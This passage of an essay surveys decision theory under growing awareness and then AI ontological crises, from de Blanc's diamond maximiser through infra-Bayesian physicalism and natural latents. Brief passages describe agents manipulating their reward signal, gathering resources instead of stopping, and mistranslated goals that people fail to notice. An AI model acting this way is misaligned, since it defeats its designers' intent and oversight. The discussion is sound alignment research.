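- If two acts differ only when it rains, she ranks them the same way whether she thinks of dry weather as one state or as seventeen.
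- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, even if the prizes come from different models.
- She can refine her states with something like coin tosses until the new events are as improbable as she likes. Doing so doesn't disturb her earlier preferences, and she ranks bets on the tosses the same way in every model.

Dietrich also assumes that any list of outcomes can occur together with any list of states. He proves that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every model and revises her numbers by three rules. For every outcome x that appears in both the old and the new model,

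U'(x) = a·U(x) + b, with a positive.

For every event E made up of states that appear in both,

P'(E) = k·P(E), with k positive.

Finally, enough events, such as results of coin tosses, must have the same probability in every model.

The rule for probabilities is much like reverse Bayesianism. The rule for utilities allows an agent to revise them only when her list of outcomes changes. If she only adds or divides states, every outcome keeps its utility, except that the choice of zero and unit may change. If the outcomes change, the ratios of utility differences stay the same among outcomes that appear in both models, but she may assign any utility to outcomes that are new or newly divided.

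Suppose the hiker values a night in the open at 1, a night in a tent at 5, a night in the hut at 6 and a night in a hotel at 9. Then she realises that the hut may be noisy. She values a quiet night there at 7 and a noisy one at 2, and thinks them equally likely. The tent's value must stay halfway between those of the open air and the hotel. But the hut is now worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, so she takes the tent instead, without breaking any of Dietrich's axioms. To keep the hut at 6, she would have to raise the probability of a quiet night to 0.8. She has no evidence for that figure and would be choosing it only to preserve a value she set before she thought of noise.

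Dietrich's rule for utilities compares two models at a time, so a series of models may have no common scale. Suppose going hungry is always worth 0 to the hiker. When she thinks only of stew and soup, stew is worth twice as much as soup. When she thinks only of soup and bread, soup is worth twice as much as bread. When she thinks only of stew and bread, stew is worth three times as much as bread. Any two of these models share only hunger and one dish, so we can always rescale one model's utilities to match the other's on those two outcomes. But on a single scale for all three models, stew would have to be worth both three times and four times as much as bread. Dietrich concludes that some agents who satisfy his axioms can't avoid revising their utilities, whereas Karni and Vierø's agents revise only their probabilities.

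His rules also don't connect a coarse possibility with its parts. He describes someone who thinks it unlikely that one country will attack another, and unlikely that the second will attack the first, but considers "war" likely when he doesn't break it down. This person can satisfy the axioms even though "war" means that one of the two attacks happens. Similarly, an agent can value a coarse outcome more than she valued any of its parts in her finer model. The averaging condition is part of a stricter standard, which Dietrich calls classical. He questions whether an agent with limited awareness could meet this standard, since she would have to average over details she doesn't have in mind. The standard is more realistic when she could easily have thought of the details, as when someone choosing a dish forgets to ask how salty it will be.

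An agent can therefore satisfy Dietrich's axioms and still violate representation invariance. She must rank two acts the same way if they look the same to her in both models, but an act may rise or fall in her ranking if a new model changes how she describes it, even if she gave no thought to how the two descriptions are related.

### The simple-minded cinema owner

The hiker's hut changed in value, but she had no reason to change the relative probabilities of anything she had already considered. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that an agent should sometimes change those probabilities too. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to see a foreign-language film at a cinema, knowing that it is either a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She expects it to be easy because she knows the cinema's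 owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

Suppose she originally thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and gives a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

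If a thriller is worth 10 to her, a comedy 0 and an evening at home 5.5, going to the cinema was worth 5 before and is worth 6.2 now. She now goes out, although nobody has told her anything about tonight's film. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the probability of a thriller at 0.5. Dietrich's rule for probabilities doesn't apply, because the new distinction splits both of the old states, so neither appears in the new model.

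Relative probabilities can also change when an agent adds a possibility. In another example by Steele and Stefánsson, a man whose partner said she would be working late sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to a warm friendship. He already had the idea of a warm friendship, but it didn't explain the visit as well before he heard the suggestion.

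Steele and Stefánsson consider several ways to defend reverse Bayesianism. One is to say that the cinema-goer is correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. They answer that she couldn't make the inference until she thought of language as something that can make a film difficult. Another is to say that "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition after the discovery, so no old probability has changed. They find this ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less interesting, because we could excuse any shift in the same way.

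The most interesting reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new distinction without changing the ratios between her old probabilities, and then revises her probabilities as if she had learned something. This resembles Armstrong's view that most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the learning in the second step. But people sometimes learn by connecting things they already knew, as the cinema-goer did when she connected the owner's character with the genre of the film.

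If we count this as learning, her change of plan doesn't violate representation invariance. But suppose she had instead divided films by whether their titles have an odd or even number of letters, which she considers irrelevant. If a thriller then rose to 0.62, she couldn't defend the change as learning.

### A tenant and a coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases with the same structure to argue that no formal restriction on which old ratios stay fixed can repair reverse Bayesianism.

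In one case, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and then you realise there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, and then you find out some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give each new possibility a probability of 0.2.

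| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

These answers seem sensible. For the singer, the ratio of landlord to Bob stays at 1:1, while the ratio of landlord to tenant changes from 1:1 to 2:3. For the coin, the ratio of heads to tails stays the same, while the ratio of heads to lion changes from 1:1 to 5:3.

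In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley endorses reverse Bayesianism for all the propositions an agent has considered. In the singer example, this means "tenant" and "Bob" must each stay as probable as "landlord". Since the singer is either the landlord or a tenant, "tenant" and "Bob" must both stay at 0.5, so you would have to give another tenant probability zero even after thinking of that possibility.

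Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a weaker rule, which fixes the ratio between the probabilities of two old propositions only if the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. A discovery that rules out both propositions counts as irrelevant. Stonehenge rules out both heads and a lion, so the rule would keep their probabilities equal, at 0.4 each. The probability of tails would then rise to 0.6 just because you learned something about engravings. Mahtani acknowledges that Steele and Stefánsson did not design their rule for such mixed cases.

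Karni and Vierø avoid part of the problem because they apply their rule only to mutually exclusive states, but someone still has to choose the states. If we treat "landlord" and "Bob" as the old states and add another tenant, we get the right answer for the singer. The same approach gives the wrong answer for the coin if we start with "heads" and "lion" and add Stonehenge, so there we need to start with "heads" and "tails" and split "tails". The two cases have the same logical form, so the difference comes from what we know about flats and coins.

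Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, develops a reply along these lines. He divides awareness growth into awareness revision, in which the agent changes her set of possibilities, and belief extension, in which she assigns probabilities to the new set. He argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. This could defend the rule against the singer and coin cases. It wouldn't help with the cinema case, because there it is clear how the old possibilities split, yet their probabilities still shift.

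Mahtani's own explanation is that people can have attitudes to possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A first-time visitor to the flat and a close friend who has often stayed there might both give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each, without either having thought of another tenant. If another tenant shouts from the shower, the visitor is mildly surprised and the friend is astonished, so their states of mind must have differed in a way those probabilities don't capture. If they already had unconscious probabilities, and some evidence brought the new possibility to mind, ordinary conditioning could explain what they believe afterwards. But when a possibility just occurs to someone, as in the cinema case, there is no evidence to condition on.

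Another way to stay within standard Bayesian theory is to include a *catch-all*, a possibility such as "some other animal". If the hiker had started with 0.6 for a fox, 0.2 for a badger and 0.2 for some other animal, the marten's probability would have come out of the last 0.2, and her ticket on the fox would still have been worth 6. Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and conclude that standard Bayesianism can't handle awareness growth. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) rejects that argument and holds that growing in awareness means becoming able to discern more. On this view, the hiker who learns about martens is refining her possibilities rather than adding to them.

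If we treat every discovery as a refinement, the agent doesn't have to add new possibilities. But her probabilities can still shift, as in the cinema example, which was a refinement. She also has to assign a value to what she can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to make discoveries they can't now imagine, and who assign a utility to the unknown consequences. When such a person discovers one of those consequences, she may well find it better or worse than she expected.

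### Preferences at a time and over time

Once the hiker has thought of noise, she understands both "a night in the hut" and "a quiet or noisy night in the hut", and she knows they are the same thing. The argument against a divided mind applies to the values she has now, so she must value the night at 4.5 under either description. Her old value of 6 doesn't conflict with this, because she has given it up.

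Her preferences should also stay the same over time if the new distinction is irrelevant to her choice. Grant and Quiggin extend their conditions for an adequate small world to an agent whose awareness grows in stages. If each discovery meets those conditions on probability and utility, she can look back at an earlier choice, set aside any information received since, and still think it was the best one. Noise fails the condition on utility because it makes the hut worse without affecting the tent.

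Where the conditions fail, it can be harmful for an agent to bind itself to its old preferences. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post about AI systems that commit to strategies, warns that an agent may later discover a consideration that would have led it to make a different commitment. Similarly, a player who learns a crucial rule halfway through a board game should be free to change her plan.

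Representation invariance therefore survives in part when awareness grows. An agent who understands two descriptions of the same option must still value it equally under both. But we can't require a possibility to keep its old probability and value once she has noticed something new about it. If her preferences change, the new distinction must give her a reason that bears on the options she is comparing. The possibility of noise gives the hiker such a reason, but the number of letters in a film's title doesn't give the cinema-goer one.

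## How an artificial agent can keep its goals when its world model changes

When the hiker realised that a mountain hut could be noisy, she could ask herself how much noise would bother her. An artificial agent may have only a utility function that its programmers wrote for its first world model. If the agent switches to a better model that lacks the objects the function refers to, the function may no longer give a value to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding the old goal's objects in the new model.

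### A goal about carbon atoms

In the standard thought experiment, an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal looks easy to define. The programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so in the agent's model every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

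The agent might later rewrite its model in a more compact code in which carbon is type 2. If the function still refers to type 6, the agent will pursue some other substance, much as the carpenter pursued a shelf 6 metres long. Under the transport condition, the function should now refer to type 2, but this is hard to achieve in practice because someone has to find carbon in a code that no human wrote.

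A different problem arises if the agent discovers that atoms have parts, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects of type 6. We would want it to count nuclei with six protons instead, but the utility function doesn't specify this.

Suppose the function returns 0 for any world without type-6 objects. The agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to nuclear physics and 0.001 to a world in which atoms are basic and something imitates the results of nuclear experiments. One plan would make a million diamonds if nuclear physics is true and none otherwise. Another would make a single diamond, and only if atoms are basic. The first plan has an expected value of 0 and the second 0.001, so the agent chooses the second even though it is almost certain that nuclear physics is true.

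Restricting the agent to models with basic atoms doesn't help, because it might then explain the nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer, built of basic atoms, is simulating them. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer.

An agent with a scrambled goal has a reason to gather resources rather than stop if it sees even a small chance of influencing what it now values. A nearly right translation of the goal may be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one, because people are less likely to notice the error before it matters.

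Even the sensible repair doesn't settle how the agent should value distinctions its programmers never considered. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. If the agent gives both the old value of carbon, it follows the inheritance condition, but the programmers had no view about isotopes for it to respect. A person who values other people faces a similar question when she first meets a chimpanzee, because she has to decide which features of people she cared about.

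An agent can keep its goal when its world model changes if the goal concerns only its sensory inputs, which keep the same form in every model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the signal in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that this signal is only a proxy for what the programmers want and that the agent may manipulate it. An agent whose goal is to see diamonds, for instance, can hold a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera.

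### De Blanc's translation between state machines

De Blanc treats each model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the machine moves to a new state. For each action, a table Tˣ holds the probability of each new state given the previous one. The agent then receives a sensor reading, and a second table, A, holds the probability of each reading given the new state. The old and new models must have the same actions and readings so that they can be compared.

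He then looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the other direction, which needn't be an exact inverse of φ. φ should be one-to-one if the models differ only in their labels, and nearly one-to-one if the models are nearly the same.

The test is whether each model can stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in a new state, the agent translates that state into the old model with φ, applies the old table, and translates the result back with ψ. The combined table ψT₀ˣφ should be close to the new table T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same must hold with the models exchanged. He measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the distance that Halpern and Koller used for updating priors, summed over the columns of each table. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

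Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(The published formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows the verbal description.)

The utility of a new state v is then the expected old utility of the states that φ matches to it:

U'(v) = Σ φ(w | v) · U(w).

De Blanc's one worked example is a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The search found several solutions, and the best gives the matches below. The last column shows how the same map would translate a different goal, in which the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

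| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if old cells were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope. De Blanc thinks it might conceivably stand one step from the end instead, because the corridor is longer than expected.

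The other goal shows that probabilistic maps can leave an agent with slightly different values after it returns to its original model. If the agent changes to five cells and then back to four, using the φ and ψ that de Blanc's search found, the second cell's value rises from 1 to about 1.12 and the third's falls from 2 to about 1.85. Exact matches still give transport or inheritance, but when a map blends old values, even the averaging condition may hold only approximately.

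The method also can't distinguish states that have the same role in the agent's predictions. Suppose a locked box contains a coin that no one will ever see, and the agent values heads at 1 and tails at 0. A map that sends heads to heads has a mismatch of zero, but so does a map that swaps heads and tails. The agent needs some further link between the old and new words to know which map preserves its goal.

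De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. He imagines that programmers would specify a utility function for one model they understand and have a procedure translate it to a family of other models before they switch the agent on. This would help only if the agent's new model belonged to that family.

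### Values that jump at old boundaries

Thomas Colthurst objected in 2013 that a carried-over utility function can be badly shaped. He imagines a robot that thinks its world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values position x at x. It then discovers that each position has ten parts, which makes 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, every position from 30 to 39 is worth 3, and position 40 is worth 4. The robot gains nothing by walking from 30 to 39, then gains a whole unit from its next step. This jump comes from the coarseness of the old model and may have nothing to do with the robot's goal.

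Colthurst would look for a smooth function that has the right average over each group of ten. One such function is

U'(x) = x/10 − 0.45.

The positions from 30 to 39 are then worth between 2.55 and 3.45, with an average of 3. If the robot considers the ten positions equally likely, these values satisfy the averaging condition but violate inheritance.

Many other functions have the same averages, so Colthurst adds a prior over utility functions that favours some of them, such as smooth or simple ones. If rearranging the states wouldn't change what any of the robot's actions do, the prior also favours utility functions that the rearrangement leaves unchanged. This is the symmetry condition again, but here other considerations can outweigh it. He admits that mathematics won't supply the whole prior, and that designers have to decide what they want the robot to do. For example, a robot's dislike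 of gambling with one resource doesn't determine whether it should gamble with a resource it has just discovered.

As noted in a reply to Colthurst, de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so U' needn't be a step function. If φ matched position 39 to old position 3 with probability 0.55 and to 4 with probability 0.45, position 39 would be worth 3.45. The third cell of the corridor got its value of 1.5 the same way. But the quantity de Blanc minimises measures only how well the models predict each other, so minimising it smooths the values only when a φ that spreads probability over several old positions happens to predict well.

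Smoothing isn't always right either. If the robot's goal is to be near the end of the line, it should value every step towards the end. But if its goal is to be inside a room that begins at position 40, the jump in value at that position is correct. We can't tell from the old model which goal the robot had, because both could have produced the same ten numbers.

Colthurst also thinks an agent will rarely need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually indicates how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, set a limit on velocities but also included a rule for combining them. Such evidence would help with the locked coin, as long as the agent keeps a record of how it arrived at its new model.

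### Armstrong's linked models

Armstrong allows matches between models to be vague or incomplete. In his formalism, a model consists of features such as temperature, a set of environments (the combinations of features that the model allows), and a probability distribution Q, which may be partial. A relation r links environments in one model to environments in another, and can link one environment to several. Refinement and coarse-graining are special cases of such relations.

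Probabilities have to respect the links. If E₀ is any set of old environments, and r(E₀) contains every new environment linked to one of them, then

Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)),

and the same rule applies in the other direction. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a sample being carbon. If "carbon" has links to "carbon-12" and "carbon-14", and neither isotope has any other link, the two inequalities force the isotopes' probabilities to add up to exactly 0.3. Now suppose the new model also contains a borderline state with links to both "carbon" and "not carbon". The agent may then give 0.25 to clear cases of carbon, 0.1 to borderline ones and 0.65 to the rest, because 0.3 lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

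Some theories don't assign a probability to every environment. A gas law, for example, gives a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount, but not the probability of any particular volume. *Technical model refinement formalism*, which presents an earlier version of the formalism, therefore also covers models that define only conditional probabilities.

If the coarse states have exact counterparts, Armstrong's relations supply the probabilities that the averaging condition needs. A one-to-one relation also supplies the map for transport. The relations don't assign values to the finer states, however, and someone has to provide the relations themselves. Armstrong thinks that features and improved probabilities don't yet fit well into the formalism, which makes changes of model harder to understand. This is a sizeable gap because he also thinks that most changes of model include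 better probabilities.

Armstrong thinks an agent's old goal sometimes doesn't determine what it should value in a new situation. He mentions a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. After Yugoslavia broke up, these loyalties could conflict, and the person's earlier preferences might not determine which to follow. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to a new situation and sometimes several. He also places a revolution in physics on the same continuum as a visit to a slightly unfamiliar place. So an agent may need to extend its concepts long before it discovers new physics.

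### Does an agent need to value complete worlds?

The methods above start with a utility for every state of some model. Abram Demski, who researches theories of agents, questions this. He argues that if utility were a function of complete worlds, an agent that is part of the physical world would need a utility function over microscopic physics, which it doesn't know at first. He prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent can assign a value to the proposition "this stone is a diamond" without describing a whole world.

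When such an agent learns nuclear physics, it adds propositions about protons to those it already has. The averaging condition then links the value of "a diamond" to the values of carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamonds, which may differ. The framework also secures transport, without requiring symmetry or inheritance. But the agent has to know how the propositions are related. It can't use Jeffrey's formula to work out, for example, whether a "carbon atom" is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons.

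Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, replied that utility can stay in the model where the designers defined it. On her view, the agent learns in more detail how the things it values behave, possibly using finer states, but it doesn't need to value protons. Suppose the diamond maximiser cares how much diamond exists at each date, and discovers that carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. It still values a carbon-14 diamond today as much as any other, but it expects the stone to deteriorate sooner, so it has a practical reason to prefer carbon-12.

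Kosoy's proposal secures transport because the goal stays in its original terms, and inheritance because finer detail affects the agent's choices only through its effects on the original states. It assumes that every later model will contain enough information to determine the state of the first one. Some designers would welcome a goal that new concepts can't alter, but the hiker would be right to object if someone had fixed her values before she thought of noise.

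Demski doubts that human values are defined in one fixed set of terms. A person may sometimes think like a classical economist, for whom individuals pursue their own satisfaction, and sometimes like a hippie, for whom places and people have good or bad energy. If she wants to respect both outlooks, she can't just average two utility functions, because the outlooks have few concepts in common. Reconciling them takes philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that she will ever finish it.

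Kosoy answers that this confuses the question of what preferences an ideal agent can have with the question of how to describe humans, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She thinks an AI system should learn from observation how human preferences change, rather than expect to derive the changes from principles of rationality. This seems right for predicting how preferences will change. But the economist with hippie sympathies wants to know which change would be an improvement, and a forecast of what she will come to think isn't enough to answer that.

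Kosoy and Demski also disagree about infinite plans. Suppose pressing a button on day n is worth n/(n + 1), and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing it a day later is always worth more, but an agent that keeps waiting for that reason never presses it and gets 0. Kosoy thinks such utility functions are strange and poorly motivated, partly because there may be no best plan. Demski wants to allow them because people might actually have such preferences, and would accept an agent that makes a limited number of mistakes.

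### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's mathematical theory of agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, extends the idea of defining values on something that stays fixed when the world model changes. The agent considers many hypotheses about physics, and each may use its own set of physical states. The designers define the agent's goal on *computations*, which are programs together with their outputs, rather than on physical states, because one hypothesis may not contain the states that another uses.

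For a diamond maximiser, the designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond is well defined and write programs that simulate it. A possible history under that theory counts as real to the extent that the physical universe carries out the computations that simulate that history. If the agent later adopts a theory without carbon atoms, it can still assess whether the universe carries out those computations.

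Each hypothesis says how physical states depend on the outputs of programs. The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that uses this dependence to work out which programs the universe runs. A program affects the physical world if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is either green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for green and 0.1 for red, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

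"Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses a set of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst expected result within that set. Kosoy says that the bridge transform fails with ordinary probabilities, because almost every program then counts as running. If an agent is already sure that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't sensibly ask whether the universe would look different if the answer were 5.

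One theorem in this theory comes close to representation invariance. Suppose the agent adds detail that depends on the computations only through the states already in its world model, such as random positions of molecules added to a description of a room's temperature. Its beliefs about which computations the universe runs and its evaluation of every policy then stay exactly the same. Renaming the physical states makes no difference either. The theory therefore satisfies transport, and something like inheritance for this kind of added detail. It doesn't generally satisfy the averaging condition, because worst-case evaluation doesn't use a single set of weights.

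The theory requires that things never get worse when added detail reveals that the universe runs more computations. Kosoy calls this the *monotonicity principle*. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room, having both must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst case. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and extra copies of itself can never be bad. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Yet people can easily imagine a world of suffering that would be worse than no world at all.

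Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory. One response is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another is that no one is certain that death is the end, so the agent can rank death above the worst case because of what might follow. A third is to accept the result. A small change to the bridge transform could free the agent from monotonicity, but the theorems about refinement would then fail. The theory therefore makes evaluations robust to finer descriptions by restricting what the agent may value. This restriction excludes some ordinary human preferences, which is a serious drawback for an agent meant to pursue human values.

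The theory also assumes that the programs defining the goal match the true physics well. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do when the defining theory involves chance. It is also unclear how the agent should treat a theory that was only approximately true, since an exact simulation of it will gradually drift from what happens in the world.

### Concepts that survive translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts an agent can be sure will survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice can stand for an agent's old model and Bob for its new one. The two may disagree about other observations, which matters because a new theory usually predicts something the old one got wrong.

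Take two separate chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Roughly, this is because both chunks contain the temperature, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they share. It must therefore contain the temperature too, perhaps along with other things.

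Natural latents are also the only variables for which Alice can have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover both choices, Alice's variable must be a function of each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem is about concepts and doesn't involve utility, but we can add a goal. If Alice values hot gas at 2 and cold gas at 5, every state in Bob's model can take the value of the temperature it implies, so the goal carries over by inheritance. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and the goal carries over by transport.

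In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when we know another. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

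A translation error that is small in bits can cause a large loss of utility. If a translation gives the wrong one of two answers with probability 0.016, the uncertainty is about 0.12 bits. If each mistake reduces utility by 1,000 units, the expected loss is 16 units.

The method also requires the two agents to divide the world into the same observable parts. Some goals aren't about anything those parts have in common. The state of the coin in the locked box isn't a natural latent, because nobody can infer it from anything else. Clara's wish that Ann should stay dry may have the same problem if nothing else in the world indicates who has the umbrella. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent.

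Wentworth and Lorell are optimistic that different minds will often arrive at the same concepts. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and that researchers find apparently human concepts inside neural networks. But today's networks learn largely from photographs, text and code that people made, so some of the agreement may come from similar data. We can't infer from this agreement which concepts an agent would form if it learned mainly from measurements of single atoms.

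### When several translations are accurate

All these proposals work best when one model fits neatly inside the other, but even textbook reductions in physics are not that neat. To relate thermodynamics to the motion of molecules, physicists have to choose how to group microscopic states. They usually also add an assumption about the state of the early universe to explain why entropy was lower in the past. Often the old theory follows from the new one only approximately, in a limit that no real system reaches. An old state may have no exact counterpart in the new theory, and two different translations can fit all the old evidence equally well.

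Suppose an agent that believes Newtonian physics wants to maximise years of happiness, and then learns that moving clocks run slow. It must decide whether to count years on Earth's clocks or on each person's own. Even for someone who spent her whole life on an airliner, the two would differ by only a few thousandths of a second, so the agent can't tell from its past which it meant. But on a spaceship travelling at 80% of the speed of light, a passenger who lives 80 years by her own clock will live about 133 years by Earth's. Suppose each year adds 1 to the agent's utility and the journey subtracts 10.

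| | Counting years on Earth's clocks | Counting years on her own clock |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on Earth | 80 | 80 |
| Travel on the spaceship | 123 | 70 |

Under one translation, the agent would put happy people on fast ships, and under the other it would keep them at home. Both match the old goal wherever the old physics was accurate. The transport and inheritance conditions don't help choose between them, because each applies only after someone has chosen a map. Most of us would choose the passenger's own clock, since we value time for what people experience in it. But the agent's original utility function didn't include that reason for valuing years of happiness.

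Translation can still work. An agent that keeps a room at 20°C can do so under any reasonable account of what temperature is. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that ontology identification covers many problems of different difficulty. Some are simple changes in the level of detail, while in others the two models lack a common measure, or the goal depended on a context that has changed. Handling the diamond maximiser's new code for carbon requires only an accurate mapping from the old code to the new one, while the carbon-14 and spaceship cases also require deciding what matters.

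Small errors in translating goals into a new world model are more serious when the agent is powerful. Suppose a translation is wrong about only one of a million plans, but makes that plan look best. A person who compares ten of the plans will probably miss it, but an agent that searches all of them will choose it. For the same reason, a translation that has worked well in ordinary conditions may fail once an agent starts looking for extreme ways to reach its goal.

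An agent that recognises the ambiguity could ask its programmers, if it can still identify them in a model made of quantum fields. It could also keep several translations of its goals and choose the plan whose lowest value under any of them is highest. In the spaceship example it would keep people on Earth, since staying is worth 80 under either translation and travelling could be worth as little as 70. This rule protects the agent only against mistakes that at least one of its translations avoids.
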